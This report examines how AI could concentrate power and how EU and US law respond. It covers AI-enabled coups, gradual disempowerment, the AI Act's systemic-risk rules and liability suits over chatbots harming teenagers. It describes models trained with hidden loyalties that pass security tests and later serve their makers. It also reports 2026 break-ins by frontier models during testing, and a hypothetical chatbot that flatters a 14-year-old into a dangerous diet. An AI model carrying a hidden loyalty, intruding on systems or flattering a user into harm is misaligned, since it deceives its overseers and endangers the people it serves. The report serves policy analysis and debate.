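Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. Coups have always needed many soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and either can refuse. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because troops did not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters would no longer need to persuade people to cooperate.

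Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of government or military commander could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. The leaders of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into its models. The models would pass security tests and later act for those leaders, for example after an army had installed them in its robots. Finally, a few people in a company or government could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design, planning and persuasion, gaining power until they could take over.

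Nobody has carried out such a coup, and the first method needs AI that can replace most soldiers and officials. So far there have been only weak precursors. xAI instructed Grok to ignore certain criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump, which was a crude form of loyalty and much easier to find than loyalty built in through training. Developers also routinely have models that nobody else can use, including most of the models involved in the 2026 break-ins. Developers could misuse these models, but having them is not evidence that anyone intends to.

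### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in six steps that humans could lose influence without a plot or a sudden leap in what AI can do.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
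2. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at more and more tasks. Companies that insist on human control lose business to companies that do not.
3. Workers' share of income shrinks. In the United States it has stayed at around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People who lose their wages also lose influence as customers, unless governments redistribute income.
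4. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens than one that needs their labour.
5. Each loss makes the others worse. Companies that gain from automation can spend the profits on shaping public opinion and policy, which removes obstacles to further automation.
6. People eventually cannot command resources or change what happens, and have no way to recover their influence.

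In the milder version, people stay prosperous, but most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. Making each model obey its developer would not prevent either outcome, because companies would still have reasons to replace people with obedient models.

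The later steps are much less certain than the earlier ones. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that handing decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people. They may keep the right to overrule the system, the ability to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement, so anyone who claims the loss of power is permanent has to explain why all of these would fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios also assume uninterrupted AI progress. AI has improved fast enough to make this assumption reasonable for the next few years, but a permanent loss of influence would require it to hold for longer.

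At first, the profits from automation go mainly to the owners of AI companies, so the early stages of gradual disempowerment would look like the corporate power that critical researchers already describe. Kulveit and his co-authors expect the owners to lose control later, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise. A policy that stopped the early stages would therefore help even if the owners never lost control.

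### Shared premises and different evidence

| | Corporate power | AI-enabled coup | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains power | Owners of models and infrastructure | One person or a small group | Owners at first, then AI systems |
| Which check fails | Customers and researchers cannot go elsewhere | Soldiers and officials can no longer refuse | The economy and the state no longer need people's work |
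| Main evidence | Contracts, accounts and court cases | The history of coups and weak precursors | Economic reasoning and long-run statistics |
| Time scale | Already under way | Sudden, once AI is capable enough | Slow, with no fixed date |

All three accounts are based on the assumption that power stays limited when the powerful need people who can refuse. All three also treat good intentions as little protection, because a careful company may lose to a careless one.

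Gradual disempowerment and corporate power differ in who can be held accountable. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on risks up to human extinction, class power concentration as a "systemic" risk, one that arises from how AI fits into society. They write that responsibility for such risks is spread so widely that the usual forms of accountability are inadequate. That describes gradual disempowerment well, since each company that automates a job acts lawfully and a court has no one to hold responsible for the combined effect. It fits corporate power poorly, because particular companies signed the cloud contracts and set the terms for data workers, and a regulator can question them. Treating corporate power as a diffuse process would give those companies an excuse much like Nissenbaum's "many hands" barrier to accountability.

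### Policies that both sides could support

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for essential services from several independent suppliers, so that one company's model with a hidden loyalty would not control the whole army or civil service. Critical researchers also have reason to want this, because a government with one supplier has to accept that supplier's prices and terms. Using several suppliers costs more and gives attackers more systems to probe, so the policy makes most sense where a takeover or a broken contract would do the greatest damage.

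Independent auditors with access to models and training data would also serve both groups. An auditor looking for hidden loyalties needs to know what a developer trained its model on, and so does one looking for abuse images or stolen work. Both groups have reason to want published rules on what police, armies and benefit offices may use AI for, with a named official accountable for each use.

Vincent and colleagues propose collective bargaining over data and ask AI safety advocates to campaign alongside writers, journalists and researchers. They warn of a "capital singularity", in which very few organisations, or even one, end up with market power. Collective bargaining over data would do little for drivers or cleaners, so it could slow only part of the process that Kulveit and his co-authors fear.

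Competition policy and labour protection also have support from both directions. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues cite the gradual disempowerment argument to explain why precautions did so little to reduce the risk of power centralisation. They conclude that the problem is a matter for competition and labour law, not for developers' safety teams. However, agreement on policies does not settle priorities, because the measures that guard against a coup, such as searching for hidden loyalties, are different from those that would get the moderators in Nairobi medical treatment or better pay.

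### Whether to restrict powerful models

The two groups disagree most about who should have access to the most capable models. Someone who fears that a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon may want the government to license a few developers, as some US legislators have suggested. They may also want it to forbid those developers to publish the model's parameters and require them to check their users.

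If each organisation with a dangerous model has a 1% chance per year of leaking or misusing it, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 3% with three organisations (1 − 0.99³) and about 63% with 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But this calculation counts every failure as equally bad and leaves out what the other organisations do. If they can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses, wider access also improves defences. A failure by one of only three licence holders could also be worse, because nobody else would have comparable technology to resist it. *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies such exclusive access as a danger and recommends that developers share their most capable systems with several independent parties. People who put catastrophic risk first therefore also disagree about how widely to share access.

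The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against restricting AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. That leaves time to build resilience, meaning defences throughout society that limit the damage when something goes wrong. A model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but email filters and banks can still stop the fraud. In their view, drastic measures against a superintelligence that may never exist would make matters worse by concentrating power.

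Narayanan argues in slides for the World Bank that restriction makes shocks more sudden. People learn to cope with early, weak versions of a dangerous ability if it spreads slowly, but if a government holds it back and the barrier then fails, everyone faces the strong version unprepared. Narayanan and Kapoor call restriction brittle because it "relies on a single chokepoint" in a 2026 sequel for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They also warn that governments that neglect resilience may later need harsher, less effective measures.

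Some critics reject the comparison with earlier technologies. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about jobs in the next decade but thinks AI could change human life more than any previous invention. A more practical objection is that, even if their forecast is the most likely one, precautions against catastrophe are meant for much worse outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and do not estimate probabilities.

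Resilience also works better against some dangers than others. A software company can repair a flaw within hours of learning about it, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months. Even in computing, two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered in 2026 had not noticed. Several experts in the Delphi study thought the best place to prevent harm is "upstream", with the developers. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel which precautions work, though, so these comments are informed opinions and do not test whether restriction works better than resilience.

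The case for restriction is strongest for specific abilities that are slow to defend against, such as designing a pathogen, and weaker for general-purpose models as a whole. Open-weight models from other countries reach similar abilities to the best closed ones within months, so a national licence could shut out domestic competitors without keeping those abilities from anyone else for long. A delay of a few months is still valuable if hospitals, software companies and other defenders get access first.

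A government that issues licences can attach conditions that limit the power they confer. It could require holders to admit independent auditors and serve competing customers on comparable terms, and it could make each licence expire unless the holder can justify renewing it. Courts and a legislature would also need to supervise the licensing authority, because a government that decides who may use the most capable AI could reserve it for its own leaders.

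## The EU AI Act: which harms of large models it regulates

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets any company train a powerful model without a license. The company takes on duties when it offers the model in the EU, and heavier ones if the model carries what the Act calls systemic risk. The legal definition of systemic risk is broad enough to include many of the harms that critical researchers describe, but the detailed rules that most developers follow are much narrower and concentrate on weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control.

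### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI. The Act has four levels of risk, according to the Commission's official overview, *AI Act*. The EU bans a few practices, such as social scoring and, since December 2026, nudification tools. High-risk uses are those that can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as sorting job applications or assessing claims for public benefits. Companies that sell systems for these uses must test and document the systems. Chatbots and some other systems are subject only to transparency rules, and the Act places no obligations on most AI.

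General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, because the same model can both write poems and assess loan applications. The 2021 proposal put almost no duties on their developers and placed them on whoever adapted a model for a high-risk use. In December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, the member states agreed on a position that gave the original developers some duties. But a developer could avoid these by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it had no good reason to expect misuse.

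In April 2023, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues criticized both versions in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*. They argued that some harms come from a model's training data and design, so a company that only adapts the finished model cannot remove them. Such a company usually cannot see the data or know where the developer's tests fell short. If the law regulated only the final use, developers could profit from downstream applications without being accountable for them. The researchers compared the proposed disclaimer to privacy notices, which rarely inform anyone. In the invented case of Ana, the cleaner whom a city wrongly refused housing benefit, one sentence in the developer's terms would have left all the duties to the vendor and the city.

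The researchers also asked for a definition broad enough to cover systems such as statistical models for allocating welfare benefits, as well as chatbots. They warned against relying on a few fixed tests, since a face recognition model can score well overall and still do badly on racial minorities. More than 50 organisations and individuals signed, according to the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*.

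People most concerned about catastrophic risk wanted something similar. In *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, asked for a definition broad enough to include systems that threaten elections or global security. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), published on the institute's website artificialintelligenceact.eu, warned that putting the burden on users could concentrate innovation among the developers.

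Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, reported in February 2023 that Google and Microsoft had pressed officials to place the duties on companies that deploy general-purpose systems rather than on those that develop them. Billy Perrigo of TIME later obtained a 2022 paper in which OpenAI told the Commission that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the underlying models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral AI, a promising developer that a former French digital minister was advising, and Germany had Aleph Alpha.

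The lobbying probably narrowed the Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to make developers of all such models assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. The compromise negotiators reached that December limited this duty to developers of the most capable models. But it also imposed other binding duties on every developer, which the three governments had resisted. It dropped the disclaimer that Gebru and her co-authors had called a loophole.

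### Two tiers of duties

| Models | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | Keep technical documentation for regulators; give companies that build on the model the information they need; adopt a policy for complying with copyright law; publish a summary of the training content |
| Models with systemic risk | All of the above, and also test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft and hacking |

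The copyright policy must respect the wishes of authors and publishers who have opted out of data mining. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence need not provide the first two items in the table, unless the model carries systemic risk.

The law firm DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) summarises the Commission's guidelines on who counts as a developer of a general-purpose model. As a rule of thumb, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The welfare models that Gebru and her co-authors had in mind do not meet this test, although a benefits office's use of one can still count as high-risk under the Act.

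A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵, far beyond the means of a vendor like the one in Ana's case. The duties for the model therefore stay with the company that trained it, much as the critical researchers wanted.

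These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line.

### The compute threshold

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Developers can estimate the number before training begins. For each token of text, the computer does about two operations per parameter to process the token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Multiplying by the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D* gives

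training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is 3.6 times the threshold of 10²⁵, which the model would cross after about 4.2 trillion tokens. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may try to show that the model is an exception.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Presumed systemic risk |
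|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Smaller model, same data | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small part of them for each token, so its training compute was about a third of the threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so the threshold did not cover one of the most capable models of early 2025.

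Legislators still had good reasons to choose compute. A developer can calculate it in advance, whereas experts disagree about what capability tests prove. When legislators chose the 10²⁵ threshold, only GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. Training at that scale cost tens of millions of euros, and only "a handful of companies" developed such models, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). As computing gets cheaper, the threshold covers more and smaller companies, while better methods let some capable models stay below it. The Commission can change the threshold in response.

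### Whether compute or reach better tracks power

The Commission can also decide that a particular model below the threshold carries systemic risk. Annex XIII lists the factors it must consider: the model's size, data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its test results, its autonomy and the tools it can use, its reach, and its number of registered end users. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

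A model enters the upper tier automatically when it crosses the compute threshold, but not when it reaches 10,000 business users. If the 70-billion-parameter model in the table had 50,000 business customers, it would stay in the lower tier until the Commission took a separate decision to move it. A laboratory's 400-billion-parameter model would be in the upper tier from the start, even with only twenty customers.

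Compute measures how much a company could spend on one training run. Few companies have that much money, so compute is some indication of power, but it does not measure whether anyone depends on the resulting model. Reach comes closer to power in the critical researchers' sense, since a company with many business customers can change the terms for all of them at once. But reach is also a crude measure. The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so 10,000 is about one in 3,000. A thousand hospitals that cannot replace a model are also more dependent on its developer than 10,000 shops that could easily switch. Applying Marciniak's test of whether users can replace a provider would require information about contracts and switching costs that Annex XIII does not mention. Neither measure covers a company such as Nvidia for the chips it sells, because the duties fall on developers of models.

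Compute is a more sensible starting point than number of users for regulating catastrophic risk, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even with only one customer. A better law would keep the compute threshold for catastrophic risk and add an automatic threshold based on number of users. Providers of models above the second threshold would have duties suited to their users' dependence, such as giving notice before changing their terms. The Act leaves some room for this, because *Recital 111* allows thresholds to take account of how many users a model may affect.

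### Four mandatory risks

The Act does not explain in detail how to assess systemic risk, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A developer can demonstrate compliance by following the Code. One that refuses has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Most leading developers signed the Code, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

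That chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk. Every signatory has to assess four risks.

1. The model could make it easier to attack people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. Humans could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model.
3. The model could make cyberattacks much easier or more damaging.
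4. The model could manipulate large numbers of people, or people who make important decisions, in harmful ways.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and concentration of power. But the company itself decides whether any of these risks is systemic for its model. If it concludes that discrimination is not a systemic risk, it need not test for it further or set a limit on how much of that risk it will accept.

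In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* removed large-scale discrimination from the mandatory list, where earlier drafts had put it. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that a voluntary code was rewriting what they had agreed. Their objection has a clear basis in the law. The Act's definition of systemic risk, quoted in Emergo by UL's *GPAI systemic risks additional safeguards*, lists fundamental rights alongside public health and safety without ranking them. Civil society groups added that companies have little reason to look hard for a risk they may choose to leave out.

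The drafters relied on another part of the same definition, under which a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the models. Only very capable models can help much with a biological weapon, but even a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate. Whether a model discriminates also depends on who uses it and how, which the developer of a general-purpose model often cannot know. On this view, the high-risk rules and ordinary discrimination law are better suited to the problem.

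The drafters' argument is good for a biased hiring tool but weaker for bias that a model acquires in training. The definition also covers harms that spread through the AI supply chain. Some models trained on LAION's data associated Black men with crime, and a model like that can pass the association on to thousands of products. Testing for such associations before release would cost a frontier developer little. The drafters' argument also assumes that the high-risk rules are in force, but the EU has since postponed them.

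The Code of Practice does cover fundamental rights in its rules on reporting incidents. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, and a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights within 15, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. However, a company that never tested for discrimination may not notice a breach of those laws.

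### Market power under other EU laws

Market power is not among the four mandatory risks or the five broader types. Like a product safety law, the Act deals with what a product may do to people, and a monopolist's product can be safe. The definition of systemic risk also refers to the capabilities of models, whereas market power comes mainly from ownership, contracts and control of chips and data centres. "Concentration of power" appears among the Code's examples, but it would apply only if a developer concluded that its own position is a danger to society, and none of the developers that Saeri and colleagues studied has acknowledged such a danger.

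The EU deals with market power through competition law rather than the AI Act. The Commission can fine a dominant company that abuses its position and can block mergers. In 2024 it decided that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was not a merger, because Microsoft had not gained lasting control. The Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers move to a rival and, from January 2027, forbids them to charge for the move. These rules address one cause of the lock-in that worried the US Federal Trade Commission's staff.

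The most relevant law is probably the Digital Markets Act, which restricts "gatekeepers", the companies that stand between businesses and their customers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is very large and one of its listed services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A gatekeeper may not favour its own products over rivals' or use business customers' private data to compete with them. Annex XIII of the AI Act also uses the figure of 10,000 business users, but a developer that reaches it may at most face additional safety duties.

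General-purpose models are not on the Digital Markets Act's list of services, so the Act covers them only when they are part of a listed service, such as a search engine, a virtual assistant or a cloud service. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for cloud computing. Marciniak considers competition enforcement necessary but insufficient, because people also need explanations and remedies while they still depend on a dominant provider. Because the subject is split between laws, different officials examine a model's safety and its developer's cloud contracts, even though a developer that depends on one supplier may find it harder to delay a release.

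### The Digital Omnibus and the order of enforcement

In 2026 the EU postponed part of the AI Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. Gao (2026) reports the new dates in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for all general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
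| High-risk uses, such as hiring and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not comply before the technical standards were ready. National authorities were not ready either. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcement.

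The delayed rules are the ones that matter most to someone like Ana. From 2 December 2027, her city will have to assess the effects of such software on fundamental rights before introducing it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Until then, the EU can use the Act to question a developer about biological weapons, but it has no high-risk rules to apply to a system that misreads payslips. Data protection law and national law still apply to her case, and the Act's bans on the worst practices have been in force since February 2025.

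The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to correct a problem, and restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If Anthropic's 2026 revenue were twice its first-half total of $16.28 billion, its maximum fine would be just under $1 billion. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

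The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that they went to dozens of companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that they covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity, so artists and publishers may also benefit from the new powers.

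The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have since become the main test of the Act. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November it also asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It asked, too, about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations, which could begin in December or January.

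The companies have a strong legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Officials may answer that the incidents reveal a failure to assess risks, a duty that developers of the most capable models have throughout a model's life. This argument is stronger for models already on sale than for unreleased ones. If the companies win, the EU will have the same gap that MacCarthy and Beier described when they called for regulation of development as well as release. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but a recall would have little effect on a model that nobody outside the company has.

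The AI Office nevertheless comes closer to meeting Bovens's definition of accountability than any other body that has examined the break-ins, because, unlike METR, it can impose consequences. But it still relies heavily on what companies tell it. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, ask the EU to build the capacity to check what developers say about compute and test results. The Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help, although it cannot compensate people who complain.

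### What a claimant must prove

People who want compensation have to go to court. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help them. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive, which covers defective products, were enough. The new directive replaces one from 1985, and member states have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026.

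| | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | New Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | The defendant was at fault | The product was defective, whether or not anyone was at fault |
| What the claimant must prove | The defendant broke a duty meant to prevent such damage; this probably influenced what the AI did; the AI's output caused the damage | The product was defective; the claimant suffered damage; the defect caused it |
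| Help with evidence | Courts could order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume that the fault led to the output | Courts can order disclosure if the claim is plausible |
| Damage | Whatever national law on fault covers | Death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data |
| Who can claim | Anyone with a claim under national law | Individuals, but not companies |

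The new directive states explicitly that software, including AI, is a product. It also makes claims easier to prove for people who cannot examine how that product works. If a company refuses to disclose evidence after a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

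A patient injured because a hospital's AI system recommended the wrong dose can sue the company that sold the system. If the fault lay in the underlying model, she can also sue the model's developer as the maker of a defective component. Neither company can use its terms of service to exclude this liability. For physical injuries, this removes much of what Helen Nissenbaum called ownership without liability. Companies still have some defences, such as proving, in most member states, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of AI whose behaviour surprises even experts may often rely on that defence.

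The directive does much less for the people in this account. As a company, Hugging Face cannot use it. A woman whose photograph Grok altered in January 2026 cannot either, because the new rules cover only products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A later victim would need a medical diagnosis and would have to show that the tool was defective even though it did what its user asked. Ana lost money, but she could claim for that only if the loss resulted from an injury or damaged property. Discrimination and loss of privacy do not qualify by themselves.

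The withdrawn directive would have suited Ana better. She would still have had to prove fault, for example that the vendor never tested its software on back pay. But a court could have ordered the vendor to hand over its test results, and could then have presumed that the missing test led to the wrong recommendation. Without the directive, she depends on national law, which in many countries requires her to prove fault and causation without seeing those documents. The EU could revive just the disclosure rule. Countries should find this easier to agree on because it would leave their own laws on fault unchanged. It would also let people find out why a system failed them, even where the damage was only financial.

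## The United States in 2026: existing law, voluntary commitments or a new regulator

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. People harmed by a large model there have to rely on liability or consumer protection law, most of it older than the technology. Several leading companies have made voluntary commitments to the White House, and members of Congress have proposed three bills that would each create a regulator for frontier models. In September 2026 a researcher's resignation set off a national dispute over which of these routes to take, and prominent critical researchers argued for relying on existing law.

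### The dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic that month. Futrelle reports that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" and warned that AI could cause human extinction by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, supported him and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

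Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and suggesting that the government let the largest companies coordinate. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not go public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety", and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly already setting up a joint standards body. The companies wanted permission to coordinate because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law.

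In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, an article for the left-wing magazine The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) called this coordination "cartelization". They suspected that the companies wanted a slowdown because they were spending investors' money too fast. That motive seems unlikely for Anthropic, which took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. The objection to coordination is stronger, because an agreement to train more slowly is also an agreement to compete less, and companies that write it themselves can set a pace that suits their own products.

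Wimbish and Dayen asked why Congress should panic when officials could use existing laws. Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also called for officials to enforce existing law against "dangerous, unvetted products", according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026). Timnit Gebru told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that company leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability. "What is actually happening is regulatory capture," she said. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute is also sceptical of claims about extinction.

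Other people who distrust the companies want new laws. On 16 September a coalition sent Senate leaders a letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Consumer groups such as Public Citizen and Consumer Reports signed it, as did the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. They asked for binding standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They agreed with Gebru that companies should not write their own rules, but they also thought advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence.

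### What liability can prevent

The main argument for new law is that courts mostly award money after someone has been harmed. The prospect of paying damages does make companies more careful beforehand, but damages beyond what a company can pay don't make it any more careful.

Suppose an AI catastrophe killed a million people, and a court valued each life at $13 million, close to the figure that US transport officials use. The damages would be $13 trillion. A company worth $2 trillion could pay about 15% of that before it went bankrupt. Now suppose a precaution would lower the yearly chance of the catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. It would save society an average of $13 billion a year (0.001 × $13 trillion) but save the company at most $2 billion. If the precaution cost $5 billion, it would be well worth the money to society, but liability would give the company too little reason to buy it.

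As a partial solution, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a company's conduct causes a small harm but could have caused a catastrophe, courts could add punitive damages for that risk. A developer would then pay for near misses while it still had the money. But courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, so many judges would hesitate to do this without a new statute.

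Under existing law, courts and regulators can sometimes act before harm occurs. A court can order a company to stop a dangerous practice, and the FTC can challenge a practice that is "likely to cause" substantial injury to consumers. But officials first have to know about the practice. In the 2026 break-ins, some victims did not notice that models had entered their systems, and no general federal statute required developers to report what their unreleased models could do. Liability works best for harms that are frequent and small enough for a company to pay for, and to prevent a catastrophe, officials also need the right to inspect developers.

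### A claim on behalf of a child

A hypothetical case shows what existing law requires of a claimant. Maya, who is 14, spends months asking a chatbot about dieting. She tells it her age and says she is skipping meals. The chatbot praises her and writes stricter and stricter meal plans, until she needs hospital treatment for an irregular heartbeat. Her mother sues the developer in California on her behalf, alleging negligence and a defective product.

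| What Maya must show | Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | The developer owed her reasonable care | The chatbot is a product, and she used it in a foreseeable way |
| What went wrong | The developer was less careful than a reasonable company would have been | The design was defective, or the developer failed to warn of a danger |
| Cause | The carelessness was a substantial factor in her injury | The defect was a substantial factor in her injury |
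| Damage | Medical costs, pain and other losses | The same |

To prove negligence, Maya needs evidence about the developer's choices, so her lawyers will ask for its safety tests, complaints from other users and staff messages about the danger. Judges sometimes use the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. If better filters would have cost $3 million a year and prevented $5 million in harm (50 injuries averaging $100,000 each), a developer that left them out was careless by this test.

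A product liability claim is about the chatbot rather than the developer's conduct. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once Maya shows that the design contributed to her injury, the developer has to prove that the benefits were greater. This helps a claimant who has no access to the company's internal information. The developer will argue that product law doesn't apply because a chatbot is a service or a form of speech.

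Causation will probably be the hardest thing to prove in both claims. Eating disorders have many causes, and the developer will point to Maya's medical history, her friends and other websites. She will probably need a doctor to testify that the chatbot made a real difference, though she does not have to show that it was the only cause. The developer may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. That defence is weak if the chatbot wrote the harmful text itself, although the courts have not settled the question.

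Since January 2026, a California law has barred developers and deployers from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. This removes one version of what Helen Nissenbaum called "the computer as scapegoat." Maya must still prove her case, and the developer can dispute fault and causation.

### Families, attorneys general and the FTC

Real claims have been similar. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk to invented characters, and Google, which had close ties to the company. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with one of the characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The judge also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January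 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

The settlement left the legal questions open, because an early ruling by one trial judge does not bind other courts. It also provided compensation but not the public explanation that Bovens's definition of accountability requires. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, and more families sued that November. OpenAI has denied responsibility in the Raines' case, arguing that their son broke its terms of use.

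The suits may still have changed the products. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and in November 2025 Character Technologies stopped minors from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. The companies were also under pressure from legislators and the press, so the suits were probably only part of the reason.

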